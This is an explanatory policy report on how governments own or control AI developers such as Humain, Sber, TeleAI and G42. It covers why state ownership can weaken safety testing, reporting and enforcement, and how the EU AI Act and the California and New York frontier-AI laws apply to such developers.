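# Safety oversight of state-owned AI developers

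## Which AI developers governments own or control

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and governments usually deal with them as regulators or customers. But governments own or direct some AI developers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund founded such a company in 2025. Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned, trains its own language models, and so do two Swiss federal universities. Safety oversight of any AI developer means that people outside it find out whether its models are dangerous, and that somebody can make it act on what they find. This is difficult when a government owns or directs the developer, because the officials with the legal power to demand answers may work for the same government as the people who have to give them.

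A *state-owned developer* here is either a public body or a company in which a government, or a fund or body it owns, holds all or most of the shares. A *state-controlled developer* is one that a government can direct without majority ownership, through board seats, special shares, officials in its leadership or legal powers. Several of the cases below are hard to classify as one or the other.

### Public bodies that train models

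In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which ETH Zurich runs, released a language model called Apertus. Both universities are federal institutions rather than companies with shares, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, appoints their presidents. Apertus came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size. It is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download its parameters and test it without asking the universities first.

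The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is a larger and less clear-cut case in the United States. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a public web page, describes it as a science programme that joins 15 federal agencies with industry, academia and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The page does not mention any model as a product of the mission. In the order, however, Trump directed the Energy Department to train scientific models on federal data, using the laboratories' supercomputers. It is not entirely clear who would own and run such a model. Universities and companies manage 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories under contract, and choose their directors with the department's approval. A model from one of these laboratories would be trained on a government computer, largely by people who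 are not government employees.

### Companies in which the state holds the majority

Saudi Arabia's Humain is the clearest example of a government setting up an AI company from scratch. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, founded the company. PIF (2025) announced the launch on 12 May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as Humain's chairman. He is also prime minister and chairs PIF. Inc. Arabia's *Saudi Arabia Launches HUMAIN To Lead Global AI Development* described Humain as wholly owned by the fund.

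That description is now out of date. The oil company Aramco has bought 49% of Humain through a subsidiary, and PIF has kept 51% (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). Aramco is due to pay the $2.6 billion during 2026 and is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets. The two shareholders had signed a non-binding outline of the deal a year earlier (w.media, *Aramco to acquire a significant minority stake in HUMAIN*, 2025), and they announced its completion on 1 November 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026).

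Humain went from one shareholder to two, but this changed little because the Saudi state and PIF together hold all but two or three percent of Aramco. Private investors hold the rest, so Aramco's 49% stake in Humain gives them an indirect share of roughly 1%. A stock market listing could change that. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported in September that Humain was preparing for one, though with no timetable or size. Even then, PIF could sell shares and keep control.

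HUMAIN's board shows state control more clearly than its share register does. The company's website lists a board headed by the crown prince that includes the ministers of communications and of the economy, PIF's governor and two of its deputy governors, two royal court advisers, Aramco's chief executive and the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, the government's AI agency. The only director without an evident tie to the Saudi state is Raghu Raghuram, a former chief executive of the American software company VMware. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN launches most advanced Arabic AI* (2025) described much the same board in August 2025, so the membership has changed little since then. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran Aramco's digital subsidiary.

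In August 2025 Humain released ALLaM 34B, an Arabic-first model with 34 billion parameters, along with a chat app built on it (HUMAIN, 2025). Earlier versions of ALLaM, the company's main model line, were developed by a centre under the Data and AI Authority, whose president sits on Humain's board. In September 2026 Humain released humain-m3, a model with 428 billion parameters, to developers as a research preview. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* reports that Humain commissioned the model from MiniMax, a Chinese start-up listed in Hong Kong, which built it on its own open-weight MiniMax-M3.

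The Russian government holds 50% plus one share of Sber, formerly Sberbank. This is enough to carry an ordinary shareholder vote, and shareholders elect the supervisory board. The government bought the stake in 2020 from the central bank, which until then had both owned and supervised Sber. Anton Siluanov, the finance minister, has chaired the supervisory board, and Herman Gref, a former economy minister, has run the bank since 2007. Sber's AI models are called GigaChat. In November 2025 it published the weights of a preview version with about 700 billion parameters, one of the largest open-weight models from outside China.

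The state controls China Telecom's AI institute, TeleAI, through a longer chain of ownership. A central state enterprise owns nearly two thirds of the listed telephone company, and TeleAI is part of the same group. The Communist Party's personnel department chooses the heads of the largest central state enterprises, including this one. TeleAI has released a series of open-weight models called TeleChat. In 2024 it trained a 115-billion-parameter version entirely on Chinese-made chips.

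### G42 and Z.ai

G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, is not publicly known to be majority state-owned, but its known investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund; Silver Lake, an American investment firm; and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a board seat. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in July that G42 was considering selling some shares to US investors.

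G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (Outlook India, 2026) describes him as overseeing sovereign wealth, AI investments and national security. The chief executive is Peng Xiao, whom *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes in support of open models at the frontier. The government can very probably direct G42, but this judgement is based on who owns and runs the company, not on any document that sets out a right to give it orders.

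G42 also develops models with a public institution, Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). In January 2026 the two released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the American chip company Cerebras. The university says everything from the training data to the intermediate versions is open to inspection (MBZUAI, 2026). If so, outsiders can examine this model more thoroughly than most models from private American developers.

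Z.ai, known until 2025 as Zhipu, is at the private end of the range. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in 2019. Their group runs the company and kept the largest block of votes when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Before the listing, investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, bought minority stakes. Z.ai publishes the GLM series of open-weight models, including GLM-5 in February 2026. It is not state-owned under the definition above. Whether it is state-controlled depends on how much weight one gives to those minority investors and to the powers Chinese authorities have over any company in the country.

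A state can also own shares in a developer without controlling it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in several competing private developers, including Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, puts MGX's gain at $20 billion after Anthropic listed on Nasdaq. That investment does not make Anthropic an Emirati state company. Proposals for the US government to take stakes in American AI companies raise a harder issue, because the government would also write the rules for companies it partly owned.

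### Why shares and control come apart

The most detailed work on this concerns China. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, used company filings and other public records as of December 2024 to find the state's shareholding in 15 companies that the science ministry had named "AI National Champions". The average was 6.17%, but ten of the companies had no state equity, and almost half of the total came from the state's 41.6% stake in Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras.

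Cheng and Lim argue that the Chinese state plays more than a minor role in Chinese AI, but works through other channels, such as board seats. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Mobile holds about 12% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek. The share agreement included a seat on the board and another on a new strategy committee that advises on major investments and research priorities. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a Shenzhen state holding company with 5.29% of the shares sits on the equivalent committee, and Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the members' suggestions.

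A government can also hold a *golden share*, a stake of often just 1% that carries special rights, such as a veto over investment direction or the choice of executives. China's Communist Party first proposed such shares for state media companies in 2013. More recently, a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China has taken small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba. The Cyberspace Administration is also one of the agencies that issued China's rules on generative AI.

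Personal ties give the state some influence over companies in which it has no shares. The founders of Tencent, Baidu and JD.com have all held positions in national political bodies. Cheng and Lim cite an earlier study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controlling owners had no formal tie to the party-state.

The state also influences companies as a regulator and a buyer. As a regulator, mostly through local governments, it steers them with subsidies, tax relief, land and investment funds, and relaxes enforcement in fields it wants to grow. As a buyer, it signs contracts with the same companies and decides how they may use government data. A company that depends on one government for permits, grants and orders has reason to consider that government's wishes, even if the state owns no shares in it.

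Cheng and Lim describe the relationship as collaborative and negotiated, and do not take their evidence as proof that the state commands the companies. They argue that founders run the business day to day, companies help shape the rules, and access to government data is more restricted than outsiders tend to assume. They also acknowledge that public records cannot reveal every channel of influence. Their evidence covers investment and strategy, and none of it shows an official stopping a safety test or suppressing a result. It does show that the means to do so exist in companies that would look private by any count of shares.

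Two specialists working from company filings classified state control inconsistently within the same paper. They call Hikvision majority state-owned, although they put the state's share at 41.6%. A footnote lists iFlytek and Ping An as controlled by state-backed shareholders, but the main text treats the state as a non-controlling shareholder in both. The specialists also note that a low state shareholding helps Chinese companies avoid scrutiny and sanctions abroad. If so, a government chooses its shareholding partly for how it will look to foreigners, and a safety rule that applied only above some ownership threshold would be easy to avoid.

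### How far behind the frontier they are

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available frontier models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three American companies that are not state-owned. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from Moonshot, a private Chinese company. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

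No comparable figure exists for the state-owned developers as a group, but the comparisons they choose give some indication of where they stand. Humain presented ALLaM 34B as the most advanced Arabic model built in the Arab world. The university claimed leading results for K2 Think V2 against other open-source reasoning systems, which excludes the closed models at the top. Humain announced that humain-m3 averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic tests, a higher score than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests measure command of Arabic, though, and provide little evidence of whether a model could help someone write malware or make a weapon, which is safety testers' main concern. Models from majority-state-owned developers seem to trail the best private open-weight models, and Z.ai, the least state-owned developer covered here, seems closest to the front of the field.

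Oversight of state-owned developers could become urgent fairly quickly for two reasons. First, these developers may have the money to expand. Humain plans 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, with financial backing from PIF and Aramco. Second, they can catch up without relying on their own research. MiniMax published M3 in June 2026, and by early September Humain had a version with further training on more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of Arabic text. A government that can commission a model this way is only a few months behind the best supplier willing to work with it.

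### The four parts of oversight

Safety oversight has four parts. *Testing* means finding out what a model can do and how it behaves. The most important kind is *independent evaluation*, done by people whom neither the developer nor its owner can appoint, pay, dismiss or silence at will. *Publication* covers what a developer must tell the public. The main documents are a *safety framework*, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and a *model report* on each model's capabilities and test results. *Incident reporting* requires the developer to tell an authority when a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. *Enforcement* is what happens if the developer does none of this, ranging from a fine to an order to withdraw the model.

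Most AI safety rules assume that a private company develops the AI and a disinterested state oversees it. They assume that the company has commercial reasons to hurry and to withhold bad news, and that the state can be trusted to receive reports, keep secrets and impose penalties because it gains nothing from the product. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess them and report serious incidents to the authorities, and the European Commission can fine developers a share of their worldwide turnover. Cheng and Lim describe that law as built on precaution and transparency, and contrast it with China's approach, in which the same authorities restrict and promote AI.

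The assumption was never entirely true, even of private developers, because governments buy their models and want them to beat foreign rivals. Parts of a government, such as a finance ministry, a court and a city investment fund, can also have different aims, and sometimes one checks another. But state ownership creates a different problem for each of the four parts. The developer's owner may also pay the tester. Publication may reveal something the state wants to keep secret, and an incident report may go to a minister who sits on the developer's board. A fine on a wholly state-owned company moves money between public accounts.

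## What ownership does to a regulator's incentives

Suppose a government's testers find that a new model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks, and they recommend a six-month delay. If a private company built the model, its shareholders bear the cost of the delay. If the government owns the company, the government bears that cost, and the delay may also embarrass the ministers the testers work for. The testers may then soften their recommendation even if nobody is corrupt.

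A government that owns shares in an AI developer loses money when a safety decision, such as a delay, lowers the company's value. A finance ministry or sovereign fund can see that loss on its books, but nobody can record the benefit, an attack that never happens, as income. The safety testers may not care about the share price, but the ministry that sets their budget might.

Ministers also want credit. A government that launches a national AI model usually presents it as a national achievement, so a tester who calls the model dangerous is saying that a minister's project has gone wrong. Testers can face the same pressure when a government champions a private company in which it owns no shares, but ownership probably makes it worse because ministers have no private management to blame.

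Some officials hold posts at both the regulator and the company it oversees. When they learn of a safety problem, they have a duty to protect the public, but company law in most countries also requires them, as directors, to act in the company's interest, so even a scrupulous official has a conflict of interest.

A private company that dislikes a regulator's order can sue or lobby, but a state-owned developer may be able to appeal directly to the minister who appoints the regulator. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer owned by the US federal government, did something similar over its Tellico Dam. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) recounts how the authority resisted federal environmental and endangered-species law, lost a series of administrative and court battles, and then won an exemption from Congress. A regulator who expects to lose such an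 appeal may never issue the order, so even if no minister has ever overruled a regulator, regulators may still be holding back.

### Officials with two jobs

Abu Dhabi set up an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council in January 2024 to develop the emirate's policies on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both the council and G42, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, is a council member. The council is not a safety inspectorate, but if Abu Dhabi wanted safety rules for advanced models, the council would be an obvious place to draft them. The leaders of one of the main companies affected would then belong to the body writing the rules.

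In Riyadh, a single agency was both rule-writer and developer. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, where ALLaM began, published the kingdom's AI ethics principles and generative AI guidelines, and it supervises the personal data law. The developer, Humain, is now a separate organisation, though the authority's president still has a seat on its board. No official in either place is publicly known to have used a double role to suppress a safety finding, but the public would be unlikely to learn of such a case.

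The standard remedy is to assign ownership and regulation to separate government bodies. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, recommends a clear separation between the state's role as owner and its other roles, particularly market regulation, in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, first published in 2005 and last revised in 2024. The US Congress applied the same idea to nuclear power in the 1970s, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. But the OECD guidelines are not binding, and Saudi Arabia, the UAE, China and Russia are not OECD members. Separation is also limited in any country where the minister who oversees the state's ownership and the minister who regulates answer to the same ruler or cabinet.

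### Evidence from American power plants and water utilities

No one has measured how ownership affects the safety oversight of AI developers. The best direct evidence on ownership and regulation comes from American environmental law, where public bodies and private firms run the same kinds of facility under the same rules.

In Konisky and Teodoro's model, a regulated organisation complies when violating the rules would leave it worse off. They argued that complying is harder for public managers, who need political approval to raise prices or budgets, and that violating is less risky for them, because penalties are rarer and appeals succeed more often. A regulator punishes a violation when tolerating it would leave the regulator worse off, and it has less to gain from punishing a public body if a legislature or court may reverse the penalty. The model therefore predicts that public bodies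 will violate the rules more often than private firms and that regulators will punish them less severely.

They tested both using records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants, 11% of them publicly owned, and 1,009 hospitals, 18% of them publicly owned, from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people, 89% of them government-owned, from 2010 to 2013. Their regressions compared public and private facilities while controlling for factors such as facility size, past violations, local income and unemployment, state and year.

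| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Air: out of compliance during the year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% in relative terms) | Yes |
| Air: high-priority violator | About 1 point more likely (20%) | Yes |
| Water: health violations | 0.02 more per year (14%) | Yes |
| Water: monitoring violations | 0.18 more per year (29%) | Yes |
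| Air: any punitive measure after a violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Air: fine after a violation | About 5 points less likely (20%) | Yes |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | About 3 points less likely | No |

Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in a summary for a policy audience in *Environmental Regulation*, described these gaps in relative terms, which make them sound larger than they are. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point.

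The monitoring result seems the most relevant to AI. A monitoring violation usually means staff failed to take samples often enough, analyse them properly, report problems quickly or tell the public about water quality. Konisky and Teodoro consider it a better sign of how ownership affects behaviour than a health violation, which may come from a dirty river the utility cannot control. AI safety rules also largely require developers to test, report and inform the public, and these are the duties on which public owners of water utilities did worst.

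The evidence on penalties is weaker, because only one of the three enforcement results is statistically significant. The two political scientists still count the water result (p = 0.18) in favour of their theory, because their data cover nearly every large utility and the effect is bigger than that of some other factors. This is generous, because complete records rule out sampling error but a gap of that size could still be due to chance. When they widened the air sample to every type of facility that reports to the federal government, the difference in violations also stopped being significant, perhaps because a city incinerator and a private smelter have little in common.

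There are two more reasons to be careful in applying the results to AI. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, including 302 of the 346 public power plants, so the typical case was a federal or state official regulating a town. A national government is closer to an AI company it owns, so the problem could be worse. A town waterworks also often breaks the rules because it cannot get the money to comply, whereas Humain is backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and could easily afford a few more safety tests. The part of the theory that best fits AI is therefore that regulators are lenient with public entities, and the evidence for that part is thinner. Konisky himself warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

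### Ministers against state companies in China

China is closer to the AI case, because the same central government owns the largest companies and runs the ministries that regulate them. In *Central Protectionism in China*, Eaton and Kostka (2017) drew on more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and civil society representatives, and collected 2,370 reported breaches of environmental rules by central state enterprises between 2004 and 2016. Six power and oil companies accounted for 62% of the breaches.

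Rank was part of the problem. In 2010 the heads of 54 of China's roughly 120 central enterprises held the rank of full minister, while the environment agency had reached ministerial status only two years earlier. SASAC, which holds the state's shares in these companies, had long judged their managers mainly on profitability and return on equity, and the environment ministry had no say in those appraisals. SASAC also holds the state's stake in China Telecom, the parent of the AI developer TeleAI.

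Regulators in one district of Shanxi province wanted two state-owned power companies to use less energy. They asked the city for help, then the province, and finally the companies' ultimate parent in Beijing, without success. They also feared that the companies might cut the district's electricity if pushed too hard.

Local regulators sometimes won against companies owned by the central government. In 2013 the environmental bureau in the city of Anqing fined a subsidiary of the oil company Sinopec 90,000 yuan for air pollution. The sum was tiny for Sinopec, but local bureaux had almost never fined a central enterprise. The bureau had an unusually powerful new head, a former vice-mayor who had sought support from the national ministry, and residents had posted pictures of the pollution online. In Shaanxi province, officials persuaded a court to freeze 22 bank accounts of a PetroChina oilfield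 that had refused to pay pollution charges, which brought the company back to negotiations. Eaton and Kostka regard these cases as rare exceptions, but the cases suggest that a regulator has a better chance when it has political rank of its own, an angry public behind it or a willing court.

Their database includes no private companies, so it cannot show that state-owned firms pollute more. It is also incomplete, and they suspect that the most powerful companies kept some incidents out of the records. By contrast, a statistical study of Chinese provinces by Liang and Langbein (2021), *Are State-Owned Enterprises Good Citizens in Environmental Governance*, found that sulphur dioxide emissions fell where state firms were more dominant, although only in provinces with few corruption investigations. Both findings may be right. A state company may cut pollution when the leadership prioritises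 it, and still ignore a local inspector on matters the leadership cares about less.

### The stakes under discussion in Washington

In 2026 the conflict between owning and regulating companies became a current issue in the United States. The Trump administration had already taken equity in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes deals that include a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel and a golden share in US Steel. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters, whereas the US Steel share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

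OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy document. On 6 June, *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (Chen, 2026) covered reported talks between the administration and OpenAI, with no details settled. On 2 July, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) carried a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* (Smith, 2026) valued that stake at $42 billion.

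A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42 billion, would give the government a financial reason to keep the company's shares valuable, even if the shares carried no votes or board seat. It is not clear whether they would carry either, and even with full voting rights, a 5% holder can rarely decide anything alone. The government would have this incentive whatever OpenAI's motive for offering the shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the offer as a way for Americans to share in the gains from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' discussion *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggested other possible motives, such as friendship with President Trump or government contracts.

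Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to go much further. On 18 June he introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over 50% of their equity as a one-time tax. The threshold is $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). According to the bill text from his Senate office, companies would also owe tax on any shares they issued later, which would stop new issues from diluting the public's half.

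Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a seven-member commission would control the shares, according to a summary of the bill. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from one party, and one seat would go to someone with expertise in AI safety. The commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. It would also name representatives to each company's board, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*. Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that he wants the commission's representatives to have equal representation on those boards.

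The commission would formally be an owner, not a safety regulator. But its goals would include both public safety and financial solvency, so the seven commissioners would have to resolve among themselves the conflict that the OECD guidelines try to avoid by separating ownership from regulation. Congress could still assign model testing to another body.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described both the bill and OpenAI's offer as proposals on 5 November, and their status appears unchanged as of early December.

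### Control, information and a passive stake

Supporters of public stakes see influence over the company as the main benefit. The Nation (2026) argued in July that dividends would be modest next to the federal budget, and that the better reason to own shares was that officials could use votes and board seats to steer companies from inside. It quoted the writer Matt Bruenig's phrase "more fine-tuned control". This is a serious argument for safety as well as economic policy. A regulator often learns about a dangerous model late and then has only blunt tools, such as a fine or a ban, while a director can see the release plan in advance and ask for another month of testing.

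Access to information is a weaker argument for state ownership than control is. Directors normally owe the company confidentiality, so what a state-appointed director hears at board meetings would not automatically reach the safety regulator. Congress could also require developers to hand over test results without buying shares in them. Control is harder to get without ownership, since few regulators can tell a company how to run its research. But a director who can demand more testing could also use that power to reduce it.

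Critics of state ownership mostly worry about favouritism. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* makes the strong claim that government ownership of important technology companies reliably leads to stagnation, cronyism and competitive decline, and argues that even minority stakes carry the risk. Most of this argument concerns economic performance, and a stagnant company can still be safe. Cronyism is more relevant here, since a government that protects its own company from competitors may also protect it from testers. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) shares Sanders's fear of concentrated power in AI but differs sharply on the remedy.

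Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* proposes a compromise in which a separate public fund would hold any stake, rather than the ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The state's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would either take no board seats or give them to independent directors with a narrow financial mandate. This would make it harder for officials to meddle, but it would also remove the influence over the company that supporters of state ownership want, while leaving the financial interest in place. Directors whose only job is to protect the investment have, if anything, less reason to favour a costly delay.

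### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a developer is worth $852 billion, close to the $840 billion implied by Smith's figure of $42 billion for a 5% stake. A safety delay would cut its value by 10%, or $85.2 billion, and prevent an expected public harm of $5 billion, such as a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage.

Suppose officials compare the $5 billion harm only with the loss on the government's own shares. If the government owns no shares, it loses nothing, and officials order the delay. With a 5% stake, it loses $4.26 billion, slightly less than the harm, and they still order the delay. With a 50% stake, it loses $42.6 billion, and they allow the release. The decision changes at a stake of about 5.9%, which is the $5 billion harm divided by the $85.2 billion loss across all shares. OpenAI's reported offer of 5% is just below that threshold only because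 of the harm assumed here. If the harm were $4 billion, a government with a 5% stake would also allow the release.

An economist could reply that these officials are miscalculating, because the $85.2 billion is a loss to somebody no matter who holds the shares. If all the shareholders are citizens, a government that counts every citizen's losses should compare $85.2 billion with $5 billion and allow the release, whether it owns nothing, 5% or 50%. On this view, ownership doesn't change the decision of a government that reasons properly, and the government with no shares is the one that gets this case wrong, because it ignores the cost of the delay to people's pensions.

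This is a good reply about an ideal government, and a useful reminder that the stricter decision is not always better. It is less convincing about real governments, because a finance ministry notices losses in its own accounts sooner than losses in other people's savings. A fall in one company's value can also overstate what the country loses. Suppose customers buy from American rivals during the delay, and those rivals gain $82 billion. The country is then only $3.2 billion worse off, so the delay is worth it to prevent $5 billion of harm. But if the government owns half of the delayed company and none of its rivals, its stake still falls by $42.6 billion.

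The Sanders fund would handle this case better because it would also own half of the rivals, so its net loss would be only $1.6 billion. Safety rules that slow the whole industry would be harder for it. The bill's summary estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion, so a rule that took 1% off the value of every company would cost the fund $70 billion. The summary also says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still lose value.

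Voters would also see the cost of a safety rule more plainly than they do under private ownership. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, which could be more than $1,000 for every American, according to the summary. A safety rule that cut share prices by 10% would then reduce each person's payment by about $100 a year.

### When the owner can afford to wait

So far the owner has wanted the release, but an owner could also want to delay it. Private developers hurry partly because rivals take their customers and investors expect growth. A state can pay for a year without revenue, and a majority owner can hold a model back without first winning a court case. Sanders makes slowing down part of the case for his bill, saying in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

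The closest evidence is again environmental. Hsu, Liang and Matos (2021), in *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, compared listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. State-owned firms had better environmental ratings and emitted less carbon dioxide. The difference was larger in countries with weak environmental regulation, which suggests that state ownership can partly substitute for rules a government has failed to make. State-owned firms, especially utilities, also improved their ratings after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

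These findings cover what companies do on their owner's behalf, not whether a regulator could have forced a state-owned company to do something its owner opposed, which Eaton and Kostka studied in China. Hsu and colleagues also found no effect where a sovereign wealth fund held the stake, which they attribute to such funds caring more about financial returns. This weakens the argument in the case of Humain, which PIF controls. A stock market listing would also add private investors, who usually want growth.

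The Swiss universities behind Apertus can more easily be patient because they have no shareholders and do not depend on selling the model. But a government that sees AI as a race with another country may push its developer harder than investors would, even if it has the money to wait.

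## Which AI safety laws reach state-owned developers, and whether penalties work

An owner's incentives would matter less if the law could make a developer test, publish and report anyway. That usually depends on a few words in the law's definitions. Some AI safety laws apply to any organisation that develops a model, while others apply to a "person", which may not include a government. Some duties begin when a developer trains a model, and others only when it releases one. Most of these laws also exclude military use.

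Three hypothetical developers make useful test cases. The first is a company that is wholly owned by one government and sells its model abroad, roughly like Humain before Aramco bought a stake. The second is a US national laboratory that trains a scientific model on a government supercomputer. The third is a defence ministry that builds a model for its own staff and never releases it.

### The EU's AI Act

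The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to a model's "provider", wherever that provider is based. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", so the term can include a government department. It can also include an organisation that has someone else develop a model and releases it under its own name. If Humain offered humain-m3 in Europe, it would be the provider even though MiniMax built the model.

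A release counts only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", though the model itself can be free. A state-owned company that sells access easily meets this condition. A university or laboratory that gives a model away for science might argue that it doesn't. The Swiss universities behind Apertus did not insist on this argument, and ETH Zurich said the developers had taken the Act's transparency duties into account.

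The AI Act's military exclusion depends on a system's purpose, regardless of who owns it. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the exclusion covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them. It applies to a private arms maker as much as to a ministry, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* mentions both public and private entities. The defence ministry's in-house model is therefore outside the Act. But a state-owned company that sold one model to both an army and a bank could not use the exclusion for its civilian sales.

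A December 2024 legal commentary on Verfassungsblog noted that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. Governments will usually be the first to judge which of the two a system serves, including when they own the system.

The Act also excludes foreign public authorities, but only when they use AI systems under an agreement on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, and only if there are adequate safeguards for people's rights. This exclusion would not cover a foreign government that develops a model and sells it in Europe.

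The Act's research exclusions matter more. They cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and models built and used solely for scientific research. A national laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and use it for its own research for years without having to submit any documents to the Commission. A private company could also keep a model internal, but it eventually needs customers, while a government can be the only customer for its own model.

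The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these definitions and exclusions, but it strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the office now has sole charge of most AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, but they cannot enter a data centre in Riyadh or Moscow.

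If such an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national regulator has to assist the AI Office. The office must also tell that regulator before any inspection. The regulator's involvement may help inspectors gain access, but it could also let the government that owns the system learn of the inspection in advance from its own officials.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both apply to a "frontier developer". The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states define a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Coverage therefore begins earlier in a model's development than in Europe, and some duties extend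 to models that are never released. New York, for example, will require large developers to send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

That would make these laws a good fit for a secretive state laboratory if "person" included the state. The SB 53 definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, do not explain the word. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), California's supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act but that charter schools and their operators were. The court relied partly on an old rule that general words in a statute don't cover government bodies if that would interfere with their sovereign powers. A court could well read SB 53 the same way and exclude a state agency or a public university. A state-owned company is still a corporation, so it probably counts as a person.

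The Assembly's version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines "person" with a list that includes companies, corporations and associations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier on the list is nongovernmental too, so an agency or ministry is outside the law. The wording also lets a wholly state-owned company argue that it is a governmental corporation and therefore exempt, though a court would probably reject this because the company sells a product like any other firm.

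New York also exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. New York's law also exempts by name Empire AI, a research computing consortium that the state government helped found and partly funds. There is no sign that Empire AI is training a dangerous model.

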